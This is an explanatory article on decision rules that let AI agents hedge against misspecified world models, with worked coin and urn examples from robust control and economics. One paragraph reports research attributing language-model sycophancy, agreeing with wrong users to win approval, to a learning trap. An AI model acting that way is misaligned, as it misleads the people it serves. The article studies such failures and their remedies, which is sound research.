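# Designing AI agents that hedge against errors in their own world models

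## Why an agent's model of the world can mislead it

An AI agent hedges against errors in its world model when it chooses actions that would still turn out tolerably if the model were wrong. Engineers and economists have worked on this kind of caution for decades because they act on models they know are approximate. Some AI safety researchers want to build it into advanced agents because learning does not reliably remove a model's errors. An agent can follow the textbook rules for updating its beliefs and choosing its actions, collect unlimited data, and still keep making the same losing choice.

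### World models, beliefs and choices

An agent uses a world model to predict the results of its actions. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that researchers apply the term to video generators, learned simulators and much else, and defines it broadly as a learned representation of an environment that supports understanding, prediction or decision-making. To study decisions, it is enough to treat a world model as a probability distribution over outcomes for each available action. Such a model can leave out nearly everything about the environment, just as a model of the atmosphere only needs to capture what affects the weather forecast.

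Some agents have an explicit world model that their designers can inspect, while others learn only a policy, a mapping from situations to actions. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that even when an agent learns only a policy, its choices contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate model of its environment, provided it can reach a wide enough variety of multi-step goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that randomise, though the model one can recover from them is poorer. The accuracy guaranteed by the 2025 result is weak for rare events. For an agent that does as well as possible on goals of up to 101 successive steps, the formula allows an error of about 0.07 on an event with probability 0.5, and about 0.014 on an event with probability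 0.01. The second error is larger than the event's whole probability, so a very capable agent may have learned nothing about a one-in-a-hundred accident.

Planning also needs a utility, a number for how good each outcome is. An action's expected utility is the average of these numbers, weighted by each outcome's probability, and the standard agent takes the action with the highest expected utility. Zhu describes the common approach of learning a model and then planning as if the model were the real environment. How well this works depends on the model's accuracy, particularly in situations unlike those in the training data.

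The agent is usually unsure which model is right, so it considers a set of models, called its model class, and gives each a weight for how likely it is to be right. The weights sum to one. After each observation, the agent does a Bayesian update by multiplying each model's weight by the probability of that observation under the model, then rescaling the weights. To evaluate an action, it calculates the expected utility under each model and averages the results using the current weights.

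Most guarantees for this procedure assume realizability, meaning that the true world is one of the models in the class. The class is misspecified if it does not contain the true world.

### A coin that the agent never learns

*Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (Lanzani, 2025) gives a simple example. In each round, an agent can bet on heads, bet on tails or stay out. A correct bet earns 1, a wrong bet loses 1, and staying out earns 0. The coin lands heads 60% of the time, but the agent considers only two models, one with a 90% chance of heads and one with a 40% chance. It initially considers the two equally likely, and it sees the result of every toss whether or not it bets.

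| Action | Expected utility if heads has chance 0.9 | If heads has chance 0.4 | In truth (0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet heads | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Bet tails | −0.8 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Stay out | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent begins by betting on heads, which is the right choice. It initially puts the chance of heads at 0.65, halfway between the two models, so a bet on heads looks worth 0.3. Every head then multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.4 model by 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44, and every tail by 0.6/0.1, or 6. Ten tosses with the typical six heads and four tails raise the odds about tenfold. After fifty such tosses, the agent considers the 0.4 model roughly 100,000 times as likely as the 0.9 model.

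The agent switches to tails once the odds pass 4 to 1, which takes about six tosses at the average rate. It never has a reason to prefer staying out, because the two bets always have opposite values, so one of them looks at least as good.

Relative entropy gives the general rule behind this arithmetic. For two distributions p and q over outcomes y,

R(p||q) = Σ p(y) log( p(y) / q(y) ),

with natural logarithms. If the outcomes really come from p, this is the average log of how much more probable p made them than q did. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as q accounts for the outcomes less well. It is not a distance in the everyday sense, since R(p||q) and R(q||p) generally differ. Measured from the true coin, the two models come out as follows:

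R(0.6||0.9) = 0.6 log(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.1) ≈ 0.31

R(0.6||0.4) = 0.6 log(0.6/0.4) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.6) ≈ 0.08

The 0.4 model fits better, and each toss raises the log odds in its favour by the gap of 0.23 on average. *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2026) sets out the theorem for such cases, which goes back to the statistician Robert Berk's work in 1966. Under mild conditions, belief in all but the best-fitting models shrinks exponentially fast, whether or not the class includes the true model.

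The agent's belief therefore settles on 0.4, and more data only makes it more certain. It keeps betting on tails forever, expecting to gain 0.2 a round, but it loses 0.2 a round on average, or about 200 over a thousand rounds.

Losing bets doesn't show the agent that its model is wrong either, because a lost bet on tails is just another head, which the agent has already counted. After a thousand tosses it will have seen around 600 heads, where the 0.4 model predicts 400, give or take about 15. A statistician would reject the 0.4 model on this evidence, but Bayesian updating keeps it because it only compares the models in the class with one another, and the 0.9 model, which predicts 900 heads, does even worse.

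Lanzani concludes that a good statistical fit need not lead to good decisions. The 0.9 model is further from the truth, yet an agent that relied on it would bet on heads and win. Relative entropy measures how well a model predicts the tosses, not what the agent stands to gain or lose.

### Why a larger model class is not a full answer

Adding a model with a 0.6 chance of heads would fix the coin agent's error, and a designer who can list the possibilities should do so, but nobody can list every possibility for the wider world. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that an agent is part of the world it models. A complete model of the world would therefore have to contain a complete model of the agent, and no agent has room for a full copy of itself and everything else.

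Even with unlimited computing power, an agent's model class may not include its actual environment. AIXI, a theoretical agent that researchers use as an ideal of intelligence, assigns some probability to every environment that a computer program could generate. But no program can compute AIXI itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that an environment containing a second AIXI therefore falls outside the first one's model class, so results that assume realizability (that the model class includes the true environment) no longer apply.

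Demski and Garrabrant describe one guarantee about prediction that still holds under misspecification. Over any run of observations, the agent's total log loss exceeds that of any model in its class by at most a constant, which depends on the prior probability the agent gave that model. The guarantee holds for the coin agent, which predicts the tosses almost as well as the better of its two models but still loses money.

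The agent's probabilities may not match real frequencies, its estimates of averages may be arbitrarily bad, and it may mistake what causes what. Its beliefs may also never settle. Esponda and Pouzo illustrate this with a fair coin and an agent that considers only 0.25 and 0.75 as possible probabilities of heads. Both models fit equally badly, so the odds between them wander at random, and the agent swings forever between being nearly certain of one and nearly certain of the other.

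### When the agent's actions shape its data

The agent's bets don't affect how the coin falls, but most agents' actions determine what they observe. An action is a Berk-Nash equilibrium if it maximizes expected utility under some belief that gives weight only to the models that best fit, in relative entropy, the data that action produces. Esponda and Pouzo (2014) proved in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* that if a learning agent's behaviour converges, it converges to such an equilibrium.

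Betting on tails is the coin agent's only equilibrium. Esponda and Pouzo's example of an overconfident worker has a subtler one. Output equals ability plus effort, multiplied by a rate of return, with some random noise. The worker overrates their own ability, never revises that opinion, and learns the rate of return from output. Suppose that ability and the rate of return are both really 1, that the worker takes their ability to be 2, and that they want to maximize average output minus half the square of effort. The best effort is then 1. But output is lower than the worker expects, so they lower their estimate of the rate of return and reduce their effort, which eventually settles at about 0.62. There the worker's predicted average output, (2 + 0.62) × 0.62, matches the actual average, (1 + 0.62) × 1, at about 1.62. The worker's predictions are now wrong only for levels of effort they no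 longer try, so an alarm triggered by surprising outcomes would not go off.

Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, use the same theory to explain persistent faults in language models. In their account of sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users who are wrong, the agent's model class cannot separate a user's approval from accuracy. The agent earns approval by agreeing, takes that approval as evidence that agreeing was correct, and so keeps agreeing. In experiments on six model families, the researchers found safe behaviour only within bounded ranges of the rewards, with stable misbehaviour around them. That pattern fits the theory, but the experiments measure behaviour, which something other than a mistaken world model could also produce.

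A misspecified model sometimes does only limited harm. Dai (2025), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, simulated Thompson sampling, a standard learning method in which the agent repeatedly draws one model at random from its current belief and acts on it. The agent wrongly assumed that rewards followed a quadratic curve. Its average loss per round, compared with the best policy, levelled off instead of shrinking towards zero, but Dai still judges that loss fairly robust compared with the correctly specified case. How much a wrong model harms performance seems to depend on whether the error affects the agent's decisions, which is hard for the agent to judge when it cannot see the error.

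### Two traditions of hedging

Control engineers found that policies they had designed for a supposedly correct model sometimes performed much worse than they should have (Hansen and Sargent, 2001, *Acknowledging Misspecification in Macroeconomic Theory*). From the mid-1970s they developed robust control, a set of methods for designing policies that work well across all models close to a chosen one. Hansen and Sargent brought these methods into economics, where they led to the multiplier rule, which ranks actions by their worst case but discounts far-fetched models. In the two economists' tests on a small model of monetary policy, robust policies did worse than the ordinary one if the model was right and better if it was wrong enough.

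Later in this tradition, Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2021), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, distinguish not knowing which model in the class is correct from fearing that none is. Lanzani adds learning, in a model where the agent's fear grows when its models explain the past badly.

Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, had a different reason for caution. They worried that an advanced agent might do something disastrous that nobody had thought to forbid. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) designed a pessimistic agent, which plans for the worst case among its most probable world models and can hand decisions to a mentor, a person or trusted policy that acts in its place. Their guarantees assume realizability, meaning that one of the agent's models is true,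 even if the agent doesn't yet know which. The guarantees therefore don't cover the coin agent, because none of its models is true.

Caution has a downside in either tradition. In the coin game, an agent that stays out instead of betting on tails saves 0.2 a round, but if it would otherwise have bet on heads, it gives up 0.2 a round. If nobody stood to be hurt by that bet, staying out is mere timidity, because the agent gives up value without preventing harm. Caution may also distort the agent's beliefs, since an agent that always plans for the worst may come to act as though the worst were true. Designers of such agents have to determine whether hedging makes them safer, or mainly timid and wrong in their beliefs.

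## Choosing a decision rule that hedges

The agent in the coin game went wrong by taking the action with the highest expected utility under its current beliefs. A designer who wants it to hedge has to replace that rule, and economists have developed several replacements. Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, distinguish misspecification from risk, where the agent knows the odds but not the outcome, and from ambiguity, where it doesn't know which of several models to trust. The rules differ in which of these kinds of uncertainty they guard against and in what the designer has to supply.

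### The maxmin rule

The simplest rule needs only a robustness set C, which contains the models the agent protects itself against. It values an action a at

V(a) = min over p in C of E_p[u(a)],

where E_p[u(a)] is the action's expected utility under model p. The agent then takes the action with the highest V.

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave the maxmin rule its theoretical basis in 1989. It explains a pattern Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. Most people would rather bet on red from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than from one with 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion, even though they have no preference between the colours in the second urn. No single probability of red in the second urn accounts for this. If a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, a maxmin agent that considers anything from 40 to 60 red balls possible in the second urn values a bet on either colour from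 that urn at 0.4, and a bet on either colour from the first urn at 0.5.

In the coin game, C contains the agent's two models, which put the chance of heads at 0.9 and 0.4. At worst, betting on heads is worth −0.2 and betting on tails is worth −0.8, so the agent stays out. This works because the true chance, 0.6, lies between the two models' estimates. If the designer dropped the 0.9 model because it fits the data badly, C would contain only the 0.4 model and the agent would go back to losing money on tails.

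The maxmin rule suits a designer who can list the serious possibilities but has no good reason to rank them. The rule treats every model in C equally, so a single far-fetched model can determine the choice.

### The multiplier rule

Hansen and Sargent's multiplier rule starts from one baseline model q and considers every other model, with a penalty for distance from q:

V(a) = min over p of { E_p[u(a)] + (1/λ) R(p||q) }.

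One can picture an adversary who picks the model after seeing the agent's action, and who incurs a penalty for moving away from the baseline q. The penalty shrinks as the concern parameter λ grows. As λ approaches zero, the penalty becomes prohibitive and the agent maximises expected utility under q. As λ grows without limit, the agent considers only the worst outcome with nonzero probability under q.

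The minimum has a closed form. Let Z = E_q[exp(−λu)], and define a distribution p* by

p*(y) = q(y) exp(−λu(y)) / Z.

Taking logs and rearranging gives u(y) = −(1/λ) ln(p*(y)/q(y)) − (1/λ) ln Z. Substituting this for u in the multiplier rule makes q cancel:

E_p[u] + (1/λ) R(p||q) = (1/λ) R(p||p*) − (1/λ) ln Z.

The right-hand side is smallest at p = p*, where the relative entropy is zero. This p* is the worst-case model, and

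V(a) = −(1/λ) ln E_q[exp(−λu(a))].

The agent doesn't have to search through models, because it can compute a single average under the baseline. The worst-case model is the baseline with bad outcomes made exponentially more likely. QuantEcon's online lecture *Risk and Model Uncertainty* compares this to Murphy's law.

Risk-sensitive control, which dates from the 1970s, already used this formula for an agent that trusts q completely but dislikes variation in its utility. If utility follows a bell curve with mean m and variance s², the formula gives m − λs²/2. *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences* (Strzalecki, 2011) points out that nobody can distinguish distrust of q from dislike of variation by watching the agent bet only on events whose odds it doubts. The difference appears only when the agent also faces odds it trusts. With λ = 1, a multiplier agent values a bet on Ellsberg's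 known urn at 0.5 and the same bet on the unknown urn at 0.38, even if its baseline for the unknown urn is also one half. A designer therefore has to decide which probabilities the agent should doubt, as well as how much.

The rule comes with a guarantee. Since V(a) is a minimum over all models, every model p satisfies

E_p[u(a)] ≥ V(a) − (1/λ) R(p||q).

If p is the true distribution, the action's expected utility can fall below V(a) by at most 1/λ for each unit of relative entropy between p and the baseline. Hansen and Sargent explained in their 2001 paper that a larger λ lowers V(a) but makes the guarantee weaken more slowly as the relative entropy grows. The guarantee doesn't assume realizability, but it is empty if p assigns positive probability to an event to which the baseline assigns probability zero, because the relative entropy is then infinite.

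### The coin bet under the multiplier rule

Suppose the data have already led the agent to settle on the 0.4 model, which becomes its baseline. A bet on tails wins 1 with probability 0.6 and loses 1 with probability 0.4, so

V(tails) = −(1/λ) ln(0.6e^(−λ) + 0.4e^λ).

Staying out is worth 0 for every λ, because a certain payoff is the same under all models. Betting on heads is worth −0.2 at best, so the agent chooses between tails and staying out. It is indifferent between them when the expression inside the logarithm equals 1. Writing x for e^λ turns this condition into 0.4x² − x + 0.6 = 0, which has solutions x = 1 and x = 1.5. The first is the case of no fear, so the break-even point is λ = ln 1.5, or about 0.405, above which the more fearful agent stays out.

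| λ | Worst-case chance of heads | Value of betting on tails |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.203 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.405 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.83 | −0.27 |

At the break-even point, heads has a probability of 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 under the worst-case model, and the bet has an expected utility of −0.2. The penalty of 0.081/0.405 = 0.2 exactly offsets this expected loss.

The true chance of heads is also 0.6, but this match is specific to the example. For any baseline chance of heads h below one half, the break-even point is ln((1 − h)/h) and the worst-case chance of heads at that point is 1 − h, regardless of the true chance. If the true chance were 0.45, the break-even point would still be 0.405, and a more fearful agent would turn down a bet that gains 0.1 a round on average.

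The break-even λ depends on the stakes. Doubling every utility has the same effect on the agent's choices as doubling λ, so the break-even λ is about 0.04 for a stake of 10 and about 4 for a stake of 0.1. An agent with λ = 0.5 therefore refuses to bet 1 on tails but accepts ten separate bets of 0.1, although it would lose 0.2 on average on the real coin either way. Splitting the stake reduces risk if the baseline is right, but it doesn't protect against an error that affects every toss alike. The rule fails to account for this because relative entropy adds up over tosses, so the rule penalizes the adversary ten times for the same error.

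### A budget instead of a penalty

The constraint version of the rule gives the adversary a fixed entropy budget η:

V(a) = min of E_p[u(a)] over all p with R(p||q) ≤ η.

This is a maxmin rule whose robustness set is a ball around the baseline. In the coin game with baseline 0.4, the agent stops betting on tails once the ball is large enough to include a fair coin, at η = R(0.5||0.4), or about 0.020.

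The two versions are closely related. *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2004) connects several such games against an adversary with one another and with the maxmin rule. For a given action and budget, some λ usually produces the same worst-case model, but that λ differs from one action to another, and the two agents may still choose differently. A multiplier agent with λ = 0.203 also has a fair coin as its worst case for tails, but it values the bet at 0.10 and takes it, because the adversary's penalty is added to the bet's value. The constraint agent adds no penalty and is indifferent.

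The constraint and multiplier rules also differ when stakes are small. Shrinking a bet doesn't change which models fit within the budget, so a constraint agent that refuses a bet of 1 on tails also refuses a bet of 0.1. QuantEcon shows this as a kink in the agent's preferences at any certain payoff, because the agent evaluates even the smallest risk under the full worst case. An agent using the multiplier rule becomes less pessimistic as the stakes shrink.

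A budget suits a designer who can say how wrong the baseline might be and who accepts having no guarantee beyond that limit. Where there is no natural limit, the penalty fits better, and Strzalecki notes that economists mostly use it because it is easier to work with. Either way, someone has to choose the size of the budget or penalty. *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics* (Hansen and Sargent, 2010) suggests, for instance, asking how easily data would distinguish the alternative models from the baseline.

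### Several models that may all be wrong

An agent often has a whole model class Q rather than one baseline. The criterion of Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues measures each model's distance from the nearest member of Q:

V(a) = min over p of { E_p[u(a)] + (1/λ) min over q in Q of R(p||q) }.

Swapping the two minimisations gives an easier procedure. The agent calculates the multiplier value around each q in Q and takes the lowest. If Q has one member, this is the multiplier rule. As λ approaches zero, it becomes the maxmin rule over Q. A maxmin agent is thus cautious about which of its models is right, but gives no weight to the possibility that all of them are wrong.

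Lanzani's average robust control replaces the outer minimum with an average:

V(a) = Σ w(q) × min over p of { E_p[u(a)] + (1/λ) R(p||q) },

where the sum runs over the models in Q and w(q) is the agent's current Bayesian weight on q. This agent fears that each model is flawed but trusts its weights on them. Hansen and Sargent's chapter allows doubt about the weights too, through a second penalty with its own parameter. Hashidate (2026), in *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility*, proves that the two penalties merge into one exactly when their parameters are equal. The agent then applies the ordinary multiplier rule to a blend of its models, averaged by weight. Hansen and Sargent consider equal parameters too restrictive for many problems.

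In the coin game, these choices matter most at the start, when the agent considers its two models equally likely and the blended chance of heads is 0.65. The table shows the agent's choice under each rule at the start and after it has settled on the 0.4 model. If a condition fails, the agent stays out.

| Rule | Equal weights on 0.9 and 0.4 | Belief settled on 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Maxmin over both models | Stay out | Stay out |
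| Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues, over both models | Stay out | Stay out |
| Multiplier around the blend | Heads if λ < 0.62 | Tails if λ < 0.405 |
| Constraint around the blend | Heads if η < 0.047 | Tails if η < 0.020 |
| Lanzani's average | Heads if λ < 0.90 | Tails if λ < 0.405 |

The first two rules never lose money here, but they don't learn, because they ignore the weights and each bet does badly under one of the two models. The other three respond to data, including data that lead them to the wrong model. Lanzani's rule with λ = 0.5 does fairly well. The agent correctly starts by betting on heads, then stops betting once it considers the 0.4 model about 1.6 times as likely as the other. It never bets on tails, so it avoids the standard agent's long-run losses, but it also gives up what it could have made on heads.

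### What the axioms require

Economists justify these rules with axioms, which are conditions on an agent's choices. They then prove that an agent meets the conditions if and only if it chooses as though it used the rule. A designer can therefore use the axioms to learn what behaviour to expect from each rule.

The maxmin, multiplier and constraint rules share several conditions. The agent can rank any two actions, and its rankings never form a cycle. If one action turns out at least as well as another whatever happens, the agent likes it at least as much. The agent also values hedging, which means that if two actions are equally good, randomising between them is at least as good as either. Someone who is indifferent between betting on red and betting on black in Ellsberg's unknown urn can toss a fair coin to pick the colour, which gives a known one-half chance of winning.

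Another condition is that when two actions are each mixed with the same certain payoff in the same proportion, changing that payoff must not change which mixture the agent prefers. The maxmin rule also requires that changing the proportion make no difference, which is why a maxmin agent ignores the size of the stakes.

The multiplier rule doesn't meet that stronger requirement, but it obeys the sure-thing principle, which says that if two actions have the same result whenever some event occurs, changing that shared result must not change the agent's preference between them. A maxmin agent can break this principle, as another of Ellsberg's urns shows. It holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. A maxmin agent that considers every proportion possible prefers betting on red, which has a one-third chance, to betting on black, which has a worst-case chance of zero.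 Making yellow win in both bets changes only their shared result, but the agent now prefers black or yellow, which has a known chance of two thirds, to red or yellow, which has a worst-case chance of one third. A multiplier agent whose baseline gives each colour a one-third chance is indifferent in both cases.

Strzalecki proves that only the multiplier rule satisfies both the shared conditions and the sure-thing principle. Ordinary expected utility is the special case in which the agent has no fear of model error. Under the sure-thing principle, the agent must average some transformed version of its utility. The mixing condition requires that adding a constant to every utility leave the ranking unchanged, and only linear and exponential transformations have that property. A designer who replaces relative entropy with another measure of distance has to give up the sure-thing principle.

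Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues use two rankings. The first places one action above another only if its multiplier value is at least as high around every model in Q, which leaves many pairs unranked. The second ranks those pairs cautiously, by comparing each action's value around the model least favourable to it. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) applies this approach to games, where the models describe how opponents will play.

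Lanzani requires the sure-thing principle to hold for bets on which model is best, and for bets on outcomes once the agent knows the best model, but allows violations when a bet depends on both the best model and the outcome. A further axiom makes the agent equally wary of every model. *Misspecification-Averse Estimation* (2026) proves that without such an axiom each model can have its own λ, which would suit an agent with a well-tested model of one process and a rough guess about another. These axioms don't address whether the models are accurate, and critics dispute whether rules of this kind are compatible with rational belief.

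### Favouring simple worst cases

The multiplier rule penalises a worst-case model for being far from the baseline, but not for being complicated. Fudenberg and Mudekereza (2026), in *Complexity and Misspecification*, add a term for this:

V(a) = min over p of { E_p[u(a)] + (1/λ) R(p||q) + μH(p) }.

H(p) = −Σ p(y) ln p(y) is Shannon entropy, which measures how widely p spreads its probability over outcomes. A positive μ makes the adversary favour concentrated stories in which one particular thing goes wrong. As long as μ is below 1/λ, there is again a closed form, with the worst-case model proportional to

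q(y)^β × exp(−u(y)/κ), where κ = 1/λ − μ and β = 1/(1 − λμ).

This favours safe actions because pessimism can raise the probability assigned to a risky action's bad outcome, whereas a safe action has no bad outcome. In Fudenberg and Mudekereza's example, λ is 1 and a risky action yields 1 with baseline probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise. Its worst-case chance of success is 0.46 under the multiplier rule and 0.44 when μ is 0.4.

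The effect on the choice itself is slight. Against a safe payoff of 0.4, the risky action's lead narrows from 0.184 to 0.182. The paper states that a large enough μ would make the safe action win here, but by its own formula the lead never drops below about 0.11. With a safe payoff of 0.55, a large enough μ would reverse the choice.

In Lanzani's model, an agent whose fear depends on how well its models fit can keep switching between actions as it learns. For example, a central bank lets its currency float, sees its forecasts fail, and returns to a fixed exchange rate. Its forecasts then improve, its fear subsides, and it tries floating again. As their main result, Fudenberg and Mudekereza prove that, with one safe and one risky action, a strong enough preference for simplicity ends this cycle. The proof assumes that whenever the risky action looks at least as good as the safe one, its worst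 case is more concentrated by some minimum margin, which already tilts the comparison towards safety. The cycle ends because the agent settles permanently on the safe action, but the theorem doesn't require that action to earn more than the risky one.

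## Checking what worst-case reasoning does to the agent's beliefs

A hedging agent assesses each action under the model in which that action turns out worst, within the limits of its penalty or budget. That model changes with the action, so the agent can seem to hold different beliefs about the same event. Other parties may be able to exploit this inconsistency, and people who read the agent's predictions may misunderstand what it expects.

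### One coin, three probabilities

Suppose the coin agent has settled on the 0.4 model and uses the multiplier rule with λ = ln 1.5, or about 0.405. To find the worst case for a bet, it multiplies the baseline probability of losing by 1.5, divides the probability of winning by 1.5, and rescales both so they sum to one.

For a bet on tails, heads is the losing outcome, so its probability rises from 0.4 to 0.6. For a bet on heads, heads is the winning outcome, so its probability falls to 0.4/1.5, or about 0.27, while that of tails rises to 0.9. Rescaling them to sum to 1 gives 0.23 and 0.77. Staying out pays the same whatever happens, so its worst case is the baseline.

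| Action | Worst-case chance of heads | Value under the multiplier rule |
|---|---|---|
| Bet tails | 0.60 | 0 |
| Bet heads | 0.23 | −0.38 |
| Stay out | 0.40 | 0 |

An agent that believed the probability of heads was 0.6 would bet on heads, and one that believed it was 0.23 would bet on tails. This agent won't bet on heads and is indifferent between betting on tails and staying out. With any larger λ, it turns down both bets. No single belief about the coin explains turning down both, because an expected-utility maximiser would never prefer staying out to both bets.

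### Distorted belief or caution

The agent still stores a belief of 0.4 and learns by Bayesian updating. When it assesses a bet, it computes a worst case, which it can then discard. An equivalence described by Strzalecki implies that its choices match those of an agent that trusts the 0.4 model completely but dislikes variation in its utility. We can therefore explain its choices without attributing a false belief to it.

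An observer can't easily tell from an agent's behaviour whether worst-case reasoning has changed its beliefs. Hansen and Sargent (2004), in *“Certainty Equivalence” and “Model Uncertainty”*, study a household that decides how much of an uncertain income to save. The household first works out the best plan as though it knew its future income, then fills in its forecasts. Fear of model error leaves the first step unchanged but makes the forecasts more pessimistic, so the household saves more and its consumption tends to rise over time. In their example, a household that fears model error and weights each period's utility at 0.9971 of the previous period's saves and spends exactly as a household with no such fear and a weight of 0.9995 would. Someone who saw only their saving and spending couldn't distinguish fear from patience, although the two households would put different values on risky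 assets.

A designer therefore has to check how the agent computes its choices. If the agent keeps its baseline model and uses worst cases only to compare actions, its beliefs are as accurate as the baseline. But its beliefs do become distorted if it stores worst cases or passes them to other parts of the system as predictions.

### Sims's argument

The economist Christopher Sims (2001), in *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty*, objected when other economists began to recommend worst-case rules to central banks. His argument has three premises:

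1. A maxmin agent violates the sure-thing principle, as it did with Ellsberg's three-colour urn.
2. If the agent applies its rule afresh to each choice in a sequence, its choices may fit no single set of probabilities. It may then accept a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that is certain to lose money.
3. Most people, and certainly most policymakers, would probably change their behaviour if someone showed them such consequences.

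Sims concludes that worst-case rules are appealing shortcuts but not improvements on expected utility. He also complains that economists applied them to the wrong uncertainties.

The link between the first two premises is easier to see in the principle's original form. Leonard Savage introduced it informally, as a broad condition that motivated two of his formal axioms (Baccelli and Hartmann 2023, *The Sure-Thing Principle*). Roughly, if someone would prefer one action to another on learning that an event had happened, and would also prefer it on learning that the event hadn't happened, they should prefer it before finding out.

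Ellsberg's urn, with 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow ones, shows how breaking the principle can cost money. Suppose the maxmin agent owns a ticket that pays 1 if the next ball is red or yellow, which it values at one third. A trader offers to swap it for a ticket on black or yellow for a fee of 0.1. The agent values the new ticket at two thirds, so it accepts.

The trader then draws a ball and reveals only whether it is yellow. If it is, both tickets would have paid, so the agent has wasted 0.1. If it isn't, the agent's ticket now pays only on black. The agent updates each of its models and applies the maxmin rule again. In the worst case there are no black balls and its ticket is worthless, whereas a ticket on red has at least a one-third chance of paying, so the agent pays another 0.1 to swap its ticket for one on red. It now has the same bet it would have had by keeping its first ticket,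 but it is 0.2 poorer. Whatever the colour of the ball, the agent would have done better to refuse every trade.

### How far the argument reaches

Sims's argument applies to the maxmin rule and the constraint version. The multiplier rule obeys the sure-thing principle, so the argument's first premise doesn't apply to it. A multiplier agent that starts from equal chances for the three colours therefore won't pay to swap the trader's first two tickets.

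Obeying the principle doesn't fully protect the agent, though. Suppose the multiplier agent from the coin game owns one ticket that pays 1 on heads and another that pays 1 on tails. On their own, the tickets are worth 0.35 and 0.55 to it. If it considers each offer separately, it will sell them for 0.36 and 0.56, giving up a certain 1 for 0.92. An expected-utility agent that dislikes risk can make the same mistake. Barlevy (2010), in *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy*, cites a proof by Menahem Yaari that expected utility is also open to some kinds of Dutch book. The agent can avoid the loss on the two tickets by evaluating all its holdings together, because it would then see that selling the first ticket exchanges a certain payoff for an uncertain one.

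Barlevy considers the choice between Bayesian and worst-case rules a matter of taste. If policymakers understand that their rule leaves them open to a Dutch book and still want to keep it, nobody can call them irrational. This defence is weaker for an artificial agent, because a trader who discovers the urn trick can repeat it against every copy of the agent, and the losses fall on the people the agent works for, whatever the designer's tastes.

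Hansen and Sargent defend worst-case reasoning as a tool for finding valuations that hold up if the model is wrong. In their account, the decision maker only appears pessimistic when acting as if a malevolent alter ego had twisted the probabilities. In the coin game, the worst case for a bet on tails is a 0.6 chance of heads, at which the bet loses 0.2 a round. A designer who knows which error would ruin the bet can check for it by counting heads. Sims accepts this use, and says that an approach to robustness that takes all model uncertainty seriously would give worst-case calculations an important place. The remaining disagreement is over whether the agent should automatically act on the results of those calculations.

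Sims would have decision makers work out which beliefs would justify the worst-case choice and discard that choice if the beliefs make no sense. *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification* adopts a similar check, which the statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1952. How much the check reveals depends on the problem. Suppose the coin agent can stake any amount up to 1. With λ = ln 1.5 it stakes 0.5 on tails, and the worst case for that stake is a fair coin. If a win on tails paid double, it would stake about 0.9, and the worst case would be a two-thirds chance of heads. In both cases the implied belief is the one at which the bet breaks even, so it depends on the odds offered. Asking whether that belief is plausible amounts to asking whether the baseline could be that far off.

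Sometimes no belief justifies a choice made by worst-case reasoning. Barlevy describes a hiker who knows a straight road lies exactly one mile away but has forgotten in which direction. Walking a mile and then following a circle around the starting point could take up to 7.28 miles. The path with the shortest worst case never takes more than about 6.40 miles, but no set of probabilities for the road's direction makes it the path with the shortest expected distance. A Bayesian check would reject this path, although a hiker with only enough water for 6.5 miles would have good reason to take it.

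Savage intended his axioms for what he called small worlds, in which a person can think through every relevant possibility in advance. An agent with a misspecified model is not in that position. Hansen and Sargent add that Savage's theory doesn't supply beliefs for hypothetical new environments, but they say the same of theories that use many priors. These limits weaken the case for imposing the axioms on every agent, but they don't show that worst-case rules do better, and the agent in the urn example still loses money.

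### Staying consistent over time

The urn agent loses because it makes a plan and then abandons it. In *Time Inconsistency of Robust Control?* (2001), Hansen and Sargent reply to critics who found a similar fault in the constraint version of their rule. The multiplier version avoids this fault by construction because its penalty adds up over time, so the agent can evaluate each stage separately and work backwards from the end. The same property led the coin agent to refuse one bet of 1 on tails but accept ten bets of 0.1.

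An entropy budget is harder to manage. Suppose a constraint agent with the 0.4 baseline can bet on tails in each of two tosses and has a total budget of 0.03. The adversary does the most damage by spending half the budget on each toss, which raises the chance of heads to about 0.49. Both bets still look slightly favourable, so the agent plans to take them. If it replans after the first toss with the full 0.03, the worst-case chance of heads on the second toss becomes 0.52, and the agent abandons the second bet.

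Reconsidering the entire original set of models can be even worse. Relative entropy weights a distortion of later events by the probability of reaching them. The adversary can therefore choose a model in which the agent's latest observation was almost impossible, then distort everything that follows while adding almost nothing to the relative entropy. When a great many observations are possible at each step, nothing limits how bad the future can look.

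Hansen and Sargent solve this by carrying the unused budget forward and forbidding the adversary from changing the probabilities of events that have already happened. In the example, the agent keeps 0.015 for the second toss and goes through with its plan. The drawback is that the agent has to remember an extra quantity and commit to it. That quantity also depends on how the adversary divided the budget among futures that never occurred, so what might have happened affects what the agent does now. Infra-Bayesian agents, whose hypotheses leave part of the world unspecified, also take into account outcomes that did not happen when they update.

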